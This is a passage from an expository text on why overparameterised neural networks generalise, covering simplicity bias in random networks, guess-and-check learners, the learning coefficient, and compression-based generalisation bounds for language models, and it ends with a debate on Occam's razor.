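A network's parameter-function map takes each setting of its parameters to the rule the network computes. Many settings give the same rule, and some rules have far more settings than others. For example, a single unit might receive two bits, x₁ and x₂, and output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b independently from a standard normal distribution, the unit gives the same output for every input about 55% of the time. It copies the first bit about 5% of the time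 and computes "first bit and second bit" about 1.5% of the time. So some rules are more likely than others before any training, even though nobody specified that preference.

### Functions of seven bits

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one output bit. The 128 possible inputs allow 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

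A few functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws. If all the functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The counts fitted a law in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(88.7r), so the most common one accounts for about 1% of all draws. If the law holds for all the functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although the experiment could only observe the top of that range.

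To measure a function's complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote its 128 outputs as a string and applied Lempel-Ziv compression, which builds a dictionary of new patterns as it scans the string. The dictionary is much smaller for a constant function than for one with random outputs. They used its size as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

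All the functions that came up often had low complexity. This agrees with an upper bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability of drawing the function f, K(f) is its approximate complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The bound doesn't prove that a network is biased. It says only that if some functions are much more likely than others, the likely ones must be simple.

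The result also holds under complexity measures other than Lempel-Ziv. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that more probable functions tend to have smaller minimal logical formulas, a measure close to what Learner A minimises, and outputs that change less often when one input bit is flipped. They found a similar pattern when a randomly drawn four-layer network labelled 1,000 CIFAR10 images.

### Turning the bias down

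Random networks tend to compute simple functions, but this correlation doesn't show that the bias is why trained networks predict well. Testing that requires changing the bias and seeing whether the predictions get worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) ran this test in the published version of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Their network again takes seven input bits, and has ten layers of 40 units that use tanh, an S-shaped function. Its starting weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

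When σ is 1, the network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. When σ is 8, it is in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The network can express every function of seven bits, so the hypothesis class has VC dimension 128 in both cases. But random draws favour simple functions much more strongly in the ordered regime.

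For each source, Mingard and colleagues trained both versions from 1,000 random settings to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs, then tested them on the rest. The ordered network made far fewer mistakes on simple sources, but both did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data would do no better than guessing on any source.

The chaotic network is still biased towards simplicity. Its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as likely as an average function. This isn't enough to make a random draw likely to be simple, because there are so many more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. This is roughly what Mingard and colleagues measured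 for the ordered network.

Suppose instead that the probability of drawing a particular function falls only as 2^(−0.8K), where K is the function's complexity. A particular function of complexity 128 is then about 3 × 10^15 times less likely than one of complexity 64. But there are 2^64 times as many functions of complexity 128, so a randomly drawn function is about 7,000 times more likely to have complexity 128 than 64.

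The earlier experiment that capped complexity for an unbiased learner also tested the ordered network, whose error hardly changed as the cap rose above the source's complexity. The cap helped the network little because the network rarely returned the complex functions that the cap would have removed. The network's bias toward simple functions also worked without anyone knowing how complex the source was, which the cap required.

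### Predicting trained networks without gradient descent

Mingard and colleagues then tried to predict which functions training would find. A function with error rate ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. By Bayes' rule, the chance of ending at complexity K should be roughly proportional to

P(K) · (1 − ε_K)^m,

where P(K) is the probability that a random draw has complexity K, and ε_K is the error rate of the best functions at that level. (They averaged the second factor over the best five.) The first factor depends only on the network and its starting distribution, and the second only on the source and the sample size. Neither refers to gradient descent.

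They compared this prediction with the functions that 1,000 trained networks learned, for three sources and several sample sizes. The prediction captured the main trends in both regimes.

The switch between regimes isn't a clean test on its own, because σ also sets where gradient descent starts, and in linear regression the starting weights alone determine which perfect fit it finds. The Bayesian prediction is better evidence because it is about right and doesn't involve gradient descent. However, it predicts only the spread of complexities, not the particular functions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a larger σ or more layers again led to more mistakes, but those problems are too big for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all. They allow that the optimiser may account for further differences, especially through the features a network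 learns.

### Guess and check

The most direct test is to remove gradient descent. A guess-and-check learner draws all the weights at random, keeps them if the network fits the training data, and otherwise draws again. The volume hypothesis is that this learner would generalise about as well as gradient descent. It gets its name because it requires the fits that generalise well to fill much more of the space of weights than those that generalise badly.

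The designer could write down all the guesses before seeing any data, so guess and check returns the first rule on a fixed list that fits, like the learner that went through polynomials in order. If the source's rule comes up once in 1,000 draws, it will almost certainly be among the first 3,700 guesses. The counting argument then limits the true risk to 5% after about 240 examples, with 95% confidence. If all 2^128 functions of seven bits were equally likely, the same calculation would give about 1,870 examples. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the guesses tried before a fit as an effective hypothesis class, whose size depends on how probable the source's rule is, not on the number of weights.

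Experiments conflict on whether guess and check performs as well as gradient descent. According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025), Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that guess and check matched gradient descent and improved as networks grew wider. Peleg and Hein (2024) pointed to confounding factors in that work. In their own experiments, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, and extra width helped only gradient descent.

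Those later experiments used at most 32 training examples and two classes, because larger problems soon need too many guesses. Pakman and colleagues avoided this limit by estimating the result of guess and check without running it. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, and an algorithm from statistical physics that takes a random walk through the settings and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. This gives an estimate of how many settings have each combination. The table shows the most common test accuracy among settings that fit the training data perfectly, next to the average accuracy after gradient descent, for the smallest of three networks (about 76,000 weights).

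| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Random guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy, so even with 30 images, a typical perfect fit has learned something. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the data grow, which would explain why small experiments went against the volume hypothesis and some larger ones supported it. The gap in percentage points does shrink for most of their networks. But the ratio of mistakes rose on MNIST, where the random fits in the table made 1.7 times as many as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. Gradient descent also did better than the random fits in every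 comparison they ran.

### Why spare capacity can help

In *Deep lifts*, published in October 2026, Madhow and Wang proved that random perfect fits can generalise in large ReLU networks. They consider a network of width W and depth D, with every weight between −M and M, and choose uniformly among all the settings that fit n examples to within a small tolerance. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can represent the source, then with high probability the share of new inputs on which the chosen network misses the tolerance is at most about

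wdWD / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms.

The proof counts the ways of placing the small network inside the large one. If a spare unit's outgoing weights are close to zero, its incoming weights can take almost any value. A large volume of the large network's weight settings therefore behaves nearly the same as each small network that fits, while a rule that needs every unit allows the weights to vary little. If a network of width 10 and depth 3 can represent the source, and the large network has width 1,000 and depth 10, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network's VC dimension is on the order of 100 million.

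The bound still gets looser as the large network grows, and it weakens quickly with label noise. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound is about W times that share, and for a width of 1,000 it is vacuous with even 1% of labels wrong.

### Width and depth

Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check can also fail completely where gradient descent succeeds. They studied the recovery of a low-rank table from too few measurements using matrix factorisation, the setting of Razin and Cohen's two-by-two table.

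Suppose the table is two by two, with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 in the bottom left. If its rank is 1, the missing entry must be 6, because the rows are proportional. If we instead generate tables by multiplying two random matrices, each entry is a sum of random terms, and the number of terms is the width of the factorisation. As the width grows, the four entries behave more and more like independent normal variables, so in the limit, matching the three known entries gives no information about the fourth.

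The first theorem is that, as the width goes to infinity, the chance that guess and check finds a good solution approaches the chance that a single random draw, made without looking at the data, is good. With normally distributed weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√width. Yet an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent with two layers and small starting weights recovers the table from suitable measurements.

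Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than all the others, so it is close to rank 1. By the second theorem, if the true table has rank 1, the probability that guess and check fails shrinks at least as fast as 1/depth. In experiments on five-by-five tables with 15 measurements, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth, as expected from the theorems.

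The first theorem requires activation functions for which reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, such as tanh but not ReLU. It also holds the tolerance for training error fixed as the width grows, and Alexander and colleagues note that a tighter tolerance might help. The columns of the table correspond to a network's outputs on inputs that are all perpendicular to one another. Photographs overlap a good deal, and even a very wide random network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the theorem doesn't show that guess and check would fail on images. It does show that a large volume of good solutions isn't guaranteed, and that gradient descent can supply a preference for simplicity that random draws lack.

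### Networks that prefer complex rules

If the bias towards simple functions comes from the architecture, it should vary between architectures. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, drew random weights for many designs and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by the frequencies of the waves that make them up, the degree of the polynomials needed to describe them, and their compressibility. ReLU networks almost always gave simple functions, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped units, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, and layer normalisation, which rescales the signal inside the network, lowered complexity, while width had no effect.

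Teney and colleagues also built a network in which every frequency is equally likely. With random weights, its functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but they found it practically useless. They report that they could reproduce Chiang and colleagues' guess-and-check results with a different loss function but not with this network.

A preference for simple rules hurts generalisation when the source isn't simple in the same sense. In one task, the label of a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15 depends on the remainder when their sum is divided by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the more often the label switches as the sum increases. A ReLU network solved the task only for divisor 10. For 7 and 4, it could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other units solved all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned a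 factor that raises the complexity the network is biased towards. Others failed at every setting, so matching the level of complexity isn't enough.

In a second task, each training picture contained a handwritten digit and a coloured band, and both predicted the label. Networks with the strongest bias towards simplicity relied on the colour, while those with a moderate bias learned more about the digits, which were the intended target.

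In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned the activation function from data, representing it with about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the function held fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve predictions on held-out examples. This helped little in image classification, where a search that started from a ReLU ended at a smooth curve much like one already in wide use. On 16 tabular datasets, a kind of data on which ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees, networks with the learned functions performed about as well as the trees.

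The clearest comparison uses the same images for two tasks: predicting a digit as a number, such as 7.0, and choosing among ten categories. Learned activation functions helped a lot when the network had to predict a number, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. They gained almost nothing on classification, where accuracy and complexity showed no such relationship. Any method that is tuned to a dataset should gain something, but the gains here differed greatly between the tasks. So the value of ReLU's bias towards simple functions depends on the task, even when the images are the same.

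### A preference fixed in advance

The designer chooses the units, the connections and the starting distribution before seeing the data. These choices determine a ranking of the rules, much as Learner A's formula language did, except that here a rule ranks high if many weight settings produce it. Some of the simplicity that appears to emerge in training therefore comes from a soft preference that the designer fixed ex ante.

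Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers arrived at ReLUs and similar activation functions by trial and error on popular tasks such as image classification. If so, the bias towards simplicity is fixed before any new sample is drawn, but it also reflects decades of earlier data.

Pakman and colleagues add that the volume hypothesis can't be a basic explanation. The tendency to produce simple rules is a property of the network alone, but whether a region of weights generalises well depends on the source. The tendency therefore explains good generalisation only if we assume that the source is simple in the same way as the rules the network tends to produce.

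### The learning coefficient

The probability of drawing a rule covers every setting that produces it. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory has a related measure for the neighbourhood of a single trained network. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most c above the trained network's. As c shrinks, V(c) shrinks roughly like c^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

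With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the settings whose loss is within c of the minimum form a disc of area πc, so λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight doesn't matter, so the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √c, and λ is 1/2. For N weights that all matter as they do in the first example, λ is N/2, so a lower value suggests the network is using fewer of them.

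In Watanabe's theory, a Bayesian learner with n examples compares regions of the weights by

nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss in the region and lower totals are better. If two regions have the same loss and their coefficients differ by 1/2, the learner favours the lower one by a factor of about √n, or 100 for 10,000 examples. Some researchers concluded that the theory explains why neural networks follow Occam's razor.

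In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse objected that a function with a low learning coefficient need not be simple. The post's example is a learner for polynomials of degree up to four, in which the constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a product of five. Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient among the natural fits to a single data point, because the parameters can vary in so many ways without changing the function.

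The example doesn't quite work as stated. If the loss is the average squared difference over a spread of inputs, each of the five polynomial coefficients contributes exactly 1/2, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial, including x⁴ and x². But a learner that computes u³x² + vx⁴, with only two parameters u and v, has the property Skalse wanted. Near x⁴, where u = 0 and v = 1, the loss behaves like u⁶ + (v − 1)², so λ is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. Near x², where u = 1 and v = 0, the loss is approximately quadratic in both parameters, so λ is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The learning coefficient therefore ranks x⁴ as simpler than x², only because the designer wrote one coefficient as a cube.

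Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, wasn't sure about Skalse's particular example but accepted that such cases exist. Murfet replied that λ measures how hard it is, in a given network, to refine parameters that are already almost right, and isn't meant to measure the complexity of a function in itself. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a learner with too many parameters can generalise at all, but agreed that it doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data.

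Other commenters argued that polynomials built from products are unlike neural networks, in which simple functions do have extra freedom. For example, a ReLU network with one input computes a line with kinks. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears, and the parameters that set its position can vary without changing the function. Skalse agreed that the polynomial example was artificial and that low coefficients almost certainly correlate with simplicity in real networks, but objected that this is a fact about those networks' parameter-function map, which the theory's general theorems leave out.

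The exponent also describes only what happens as c goes to zero. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) instead estimates the volume of the neighbourhood, which contains all nearby settings that behave almost like the trained network. Networks that had overfitted had smaller neighbourhoods than those that generalised well. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of randomly drawing a particular language model with 31 million parameters, to within a small tolerance, is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Specifying such an unlikely event takes about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per parameter, more than the 32 bits that computers commonly use to store one. They note that their method tends to underestimate the volume, so the true number of bits may be lower.

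## Language models: guarantees from compressed size

If we know how many bits it takes to specify a trained network, we can calculate an upper bound on its true risk. The bound comes from the theorem behind minimum description length, the version of structural risk minimisation that puts each rule in a separate class. Here the description is the file that stores the network.

The designer first fixes a code, which assigns every rule a string of bits, and a rule h whose string has K(h) bits gets the prior weight 2^−K(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every rule is at most its training error plus

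√((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

This is the countable-class bound.

With a billion independent examples and δ at 5%, a network whose code takes 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) has an error term of about 0.06. A network with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 112 billion bits, which raises the error term to about 6 and makes the bound vacuous. Reaching 0.06 would require compressing that file by a factor of 11,200.

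The code doesn't have to be the shortest possible, because a longer one only loosens the bound. Wilson describes the procedure as training a network, measuring its training error, storing the network in a file and counting the file's bits.

### A code chosen first and a length measured later

The designer must choose the code before seeing the data, but learns the length of the trained network's string only after training. The bound therefore measures ex post simplicity using a ranking fixed ex ante. It is valid even if training doesn't follow that ranking or the source's rule ranks low in it, but it is loose if the ranking suits the problem badly.

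The bound is much tighter for Learner A than for Learner B. If each symbol in a formula takes 4 bits, the error term after 200 examples is 0.12 for Learner A's one-symbol rule and 3.9 for Learner B's table, which has about 2,200 symbols.

The bound also limits how far anyone can compress a network that has memorised random labels. A network that fits 50,000 random CIFAR10 labels has a training error of 0 and a true risk of 90%, so a valid error term must be at least 0.9. At δ = 5%, this means that, with probability at least 95%, a code fixed in advance can't describe such a network in fewer than about 117,000 bits. This minimum doesn't apply to networks trained on true labels, so code length can pass Zhang and colleagues' random-label test.

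### Paying for a spread of rules

PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the late 1990s, apply to a probability distribution over rules instead of a single rule. The designer fixes a prior distribution P, and training produces another distribution, Q. The bound limits the average true risk of a rule drawn from Q. It replaces K(h) ln 2 with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q, plus a small logarithmic term. This divergence is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over rules h drawn from Q.

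For example, suppose a weight can take 65,536 values, all equally likely under the prior, and 1,024 of them work equally well. Specifying one value takes 16 bits. If Q is spread evenly over the 1,024 good values, the divergence is 6 bits. A network whose weights can vary a lot without changing its predictions therefore gets a better guarantee. If Q puts all its probability on one rule h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the bound is nearly the same as the countable-class bound.

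In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used a PAC-Bayes bound to get a useful guarantee for networks with many more parameters than training examples. Wilson reports that the bound was informative for networks trained on real MNIST digits but vacuous for networks trained on noisy ones. In 2019, Wenda Zhou and colleagues extended such guarantees to ImageNet by compressing the networks. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) explains that their approach shortens the code describing a network by training fewer parameters or rounding the weights. By 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues had guaranteed, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR10 for a network with millions of parameters.

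### The first bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. If the model gives probability zero to a token that then occurs, the loss is infinite. The countable-class bound requires a loss with a limited range, so it doesn't apply directly.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a 1% weight on guessing, every token has a probability of at least about one in 5 million. The loss then never exceeds about 22 bits per token, and the mixing adds at most 0.015 bits per token. The error term has to be multiplied by the range of the loss, which is about 22 bits here.

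The theorem also assumes independent examples, but tokens in a text depend on one another. Lotfi and colleagues therefore counted each document as one example, which leaves far fewer examples. If 9 billion tokens form 9 million documents, a code of 10 million bits gives a gap of about 14 bits per token, almost as large as the loss from random guessing, which is 15.6 bits per token.

Training only a short list of numbers made the codes much shorter. A fixed random projection expands this list into changes to the network's starting weights. A random seed can regenerate the starting weights and the projection, so the code needs to store only the seed and the list. This method gave the first useful bounds for language models, including some with over 800 million parameters, but the model with the best bound wrote ungrammatical text.

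### Counting tokens instead of documents

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to count every token as a data point. It compares the model's loss on each token with its average loss if the source redrew that token after the same context. For a model fixed in advance, this difference is zero on average, whatever came before. Azuma's inequality therefore gives the same kind of bound on the sum of these differences as it would if they were independent. With 9 billion tokens, the 10-million-bit code gives a gap of about 0.44 bits instead of 14.

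The larger sample allowed milder compression. The table shows bounds for published models with their weights rounded (to 2 bits each for LLaMA2). The GPT-2 bounds use 9 billion tokens, and the LLaMA2 bounds use 1.2 trillion.

| Model | Parameters | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
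| LLaMA2 | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2 | 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2 | 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

For comparison, Lotfi and colleagues calculated bounds for Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of short sequences. The bound is 10.5 bits for a chain that uses one previous token and 22.4 for a chain that uses four, which is worse than guessing because the chain has to store so many counts. The bound of about 7.6 for the smallest GPT-2 therefore shows that the model has learned more than the frequencies of short phrases.

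The guarantee covers new continuations of contexts in the sample, but not new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that it is still informative, because many different tokens can follow most contexts. They estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with the models' accuracy on other tasks.

### Compute-optimal models

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, studied Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. They rounded the weights to 4 bits each, so the encoded weights take up 0.2 bits, or 0.14 nats, per training token.

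At that rate, the bound from Azuma's inequality would leave a gap of roughly 3.5 nats per token, because it multiplies the largest possible range of the loss by a square root. Finzi and colleagues also treat tokens as a dependent sequence, but their inequality depends on how much the loss actually varies. It multiplies the range by the code length per token, 0.14, and multiplies much smaller quantities by the square root of that length, 0.37. In a worked example, they get a gap of about 1.8 nats, while random guessing has a loss of about 11.

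The number of parameters per token is the same for every compute-optimal model, so it can't explain why larger models get better bounds. Finzi and colleagues attribute the improvement to two other changes. In larger models the loss varies less from token to token, and rounding the weights to 4 bits does less damage.

### Coding what the network learned

Four bits per parameter reflects the storage format more than what the network has learned. A huge network trained on three sentences can't have learned much, but its weights would still take 4 bits each. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) instead encode the corrections a network receives during training.

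They use two networks, a student and a teacher. The teacher trains on real data. At each step, the student generates numbered candidate batches of text, and the teacher accepts one. The selection procedure makes the accepted batches follow the teacher's distribution. The student trains on the accepted batch, and the code records only its number. Anyone with these numbers, the student's starting weights and the random seed can repeat the student's training exactly, without the teacher or the real data.

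Suppose the student gives a sentence probability 1/1,000 and the teacher gives it 1/250. Encoding the sentence with the student's probabilities takes about 10 bits. Pointing to it among candidates drawn from the student takes only about 2 bits, because the teacher's probability is four times the student's. The average number of bits per step is close to the KL divergence between the two networks, so it is small once the student's predictions are close to the teacher's.

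The designer fixes the starting weights, the seed and the training procedure before any data arrive, so every possible list of numbers already corresponds to one student. A rule is simple in this code if the student can reach it with few corrections.

Qiu and colleagues trained models on text split into single characters, with 96 possible symbols. With 2 billion characters of data, the bound on the loss fell from 1.51 nats for a model with 1.7 million parameters to 1.38 nats for one with 247 million. Guessing uniformly among the symbols would give a loss of 4.56 nats. With 20 characters per parameter, the gap for the largest model was 0.26 nats.

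The bounds for models of up to a billion parameters on web text were tighter than those from a hypothetical 4-bit code that loses no accuracy. The code length per parameter also fell as compute-optimal models grew, except among the smallest models. If that trend continues, the bound on the generalization gap will shrink towards zero.

The code length also depends on the training data. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling but its code got longer, and the bound was best after about one pass. After a single pass through 5 billion tokens, models trained on text had the longest codes, followed by models trained on images. Models trained on random strings or simple repetition had short codes, since neither contains much for a network to learn.

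Qiu and colleagues calculated these lengths without producing the codes, because the time needed to find a suitable candidate grows exponentially with the disagreement between the networks. The bound requires only that the code exist. For one model, they estimated a 99% probability that random variation would add less than 1% to the calculated length.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends these guarantees to models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

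### Wilson's soft inductive bias

Wilson uses these bounds to argue generally against restricting the hypothesis class, the traditional way to prevent overfitting. Wilson considers such restrictions unnecessary and often harmful, because the process that generates the data may not satisfy them. Wilson recommends instead allowing any rule that could describe the data and adding a soft inductive bias, a preference among rules that excludes none of them.

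Rotating a molecule doesn't change its chemical properties. A designer can build a network that must treat rotated copies the same, or one that is only biased toward doing so. Wilson reports that the bias worked as well as the strict constraint, and that the biased network became almost perfectly symmetric after training on very little data. When the data were only roughly symmetric, the biased network did much better than the constrained one.

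Structural risk minimisation also expresses a preference, but Wilson thinks designers usually use it to choose a class of moderate size. Wilson criticises a similar habit in Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook, which uses a Bayesian comparison to select a polynomial of intermediate degree. That result depends on giving every coefficient the same prior. Under a prior where coefficients tend to shrink as the power rises, as in Wilson's own polynomial, the same comparison could favour an arbitrarily high degree.

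Wilson argues that the soft bias in neural networks is a preference for compressible rules, and that it gets stronger as networks grow. Wilson cites Micah Goldblum and colleagues, who found that both neural networks and real-world data tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity. This would explain why one design can succeed with text, images and tables.

### The network that the guarantee covers

One objection is that these bounds often apply to a compressed substitute for the network people use. Wilson replies that substitutes often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the more recent bounds don't need drastic compression. This reply is convincing for the LLaMA2 bounds, since people can download and run the rounded versions, but less so for the early language models that wrote ungrammatical text. Qiu and colleagues' guarantee covers the student, which learns only from text it generated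 itself, but not the teacher.

A bound on the substitute's errors can still limit the original's errors if the two rarely disagree. If a compressed image classifier is wrong on at most 16.6% of new images and disagrees with the original on at most 3%, the original is wrong on at most 19.6%. Estimating the disagreement takes fresh images but no labels. *Bound to Disagree* derives its guarantees this way.

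*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) similarly uses a substitute for the original model, built from a limited pool of concepts. Specifying which 1,000 concepts are chosen from a dictionary of 100,000 takes at most about 5,600 nats. With a million examples and a loss between 0 and 1, that adds about 0.05 to the bound. The bound also includes terms for the measured difference in loss between the original model and the substitute, and for inputs that the pool doesn't cover.

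### What the code length leaves unexplained

The countable-class bound gives the same guarantee for a rule however it was found, even if a person typed in the weights by hand. Wilson considers this an advantage because the bound works for any training method. But it also means the bound can show that a trained network is simple without showing why training found a simple one. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why the complexity is low.

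Wilson tentatively explains the stronger bias in larger networks with a form of the volume hypothesis. In this version, adding parameters increases the volume of flat solutions, where the weights can change without much effect, faster than the volume of bad ones. Wilson relies partly on disputed guess-and-check experiments by Chiang and colleagues, and calls the reason for the stronger bias an open question.

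### Defending the choice of code

Description length depends on the language, but Wilson notes that the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity limits how much. We can translate a program from one general-purpose language into another by putting a compiler in front of it, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by at most the length of the compiler. Wilson puts that length at no more than kilobytes in typical cases.

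With a billion examples, this hardly matters, since adding a 10-kilobyte compiler to the 10-million-bit code raises the error term from 0.0589 to 0.0591. But with the 200 examples that Learner A had, the compiler alone would give an error term of about 12. The theorem also concerns the shortest possible descriptions, which nobody can compute, while published bounds use particular compression methods.

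Those methods can disagree about which network is simpler. With 2-bit weights, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model gets a worse bound than the 7-billion-parameter one, although it fits the training text better. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, however, larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. Anyone claiming that larger networks learn simpler rules therefore needs a reason to trust one code over another. Every code gives an upper limit on complexity, so a shorter one is better evidence, but a long one may only mean that nobody has found a good way to compress the network.

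The choice of prior matters most when data are scarce. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers learners that search for a good prompt while leaving the language model unchanged. Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the designer weights all such prompts equally. With 100 examples, the error term is about 1.05, which makes the bound vacuous. If the designer instead uses another language model's probabilities as the prior, and the chosen prompt takes only 3 bits per token under that model, the error term falls to 0.47. The prompt and examples are unchanged, so the improvement comes entirely from the knowledge of language in the prior.

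## Whether simplicity selected in training counts as Occam's razor

Compression bounds don't explain why a short rule fits the data. Many researchers explain it by Occam's razor, saying that training favors simple rules and that simple rules tend to predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this explanation relies on a classical principle that doesn't apply to this case.

### A razor for perfect fits

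In the survey *Fit without fear*, Belkin (2021) gives a prominent version of the view that simplicity selected in training counts as Occam's razor. Belkin describes the survey as subjective and partly conjectural. In passages that Sterkenburg and colleagues quote, Belkin calls for a new "theory of induction" to account for learners that fit their data perfectly and still predict well. Its guiding principle would be to select the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly, which Belkin calls "a very pure form of Occam's razor".

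Sterkenburg and colleagues find the same line of reasoning in many other accounts. The theorist identifies how training breaks ties among perfect fits, for example by preferring a low norm in linear regression, then describes this as a preference for simplicity and concludes that the preference is good for prediction. Bayesian accounts, such as those of Wilson and of Mingard and colleagues, put the preference into a prior. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin instead split the learned function into a simple part, which does the predicting, and a spiky part, which fits the noise and does little harm.

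None of these learners gives up any fit for the sake of simplicity, as structural risk minimisation does.

### A class or a single rule

In the classical explanation, a learner generalises well because its hypothesis class is simple or because it trades fit for simplicity. In the newer explanation, the class is complex and the learner selects a simple rule from it. "Simple" now means smooth, low in norm or short to describe, which are properties of a single rule.

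Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects such a property to good generalisation in the way the fundamental theorem connects capacity to it. Without one, they argue, calling the property "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle. They add that almost any preference could pass as a preference for simplicity, because any preference narrows down the possibilities. One could even call the new explanation a complexity principle, since it needs a class large enough to fit anything.

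The assumption also includes a choice of language or, for a norm, a choice of units. Anyone who attributes good predictions to a low norm must also explain why those units were the right ones.

The countable-class bound looks like a counterexample, because it limits an individual rule's true risk. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply to Wilson that such a bound is tight only under a suitable prior. That reply is not enough by itself, because a small class is likewise useful only if it happens to contain a good rule.

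A stronger reason to agree with them is that the bound is tighter for any rule with a short name in the designer's code, even a table filled in by coin tosses. So a theorem does cover single rules, but only as members of a small set the designer chose beforehand.

The two explanations also differ in what happens when the designer's assumptions are wrong. Suppose the source labels the 10-bit strings from a table of coin tosses. With 200 examples, ERM on the twelve one-symbol formulas typically returns a rule with a true risk of about 49%, and its training error of about 44% shows that the rule is bad. Learner A's rule has a true risk of about 41%, but its training error is 0, which gives no sign of the high risk.

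Any learner that always fits its training data perfectly has a gap equal to its true risk, so the gap can be small only if the learner's preference suits the source. This is why Sterkenburg and colleagues hold that the classical norms need no assumption that the world is simple, while the new razor needs an assumption of this kind. Learner A's formula for coin-toss labels would be very long, which would be another warning sign. But using that sign with a neural network requires measuring the complexity of the trained network, as the compression bounds do.

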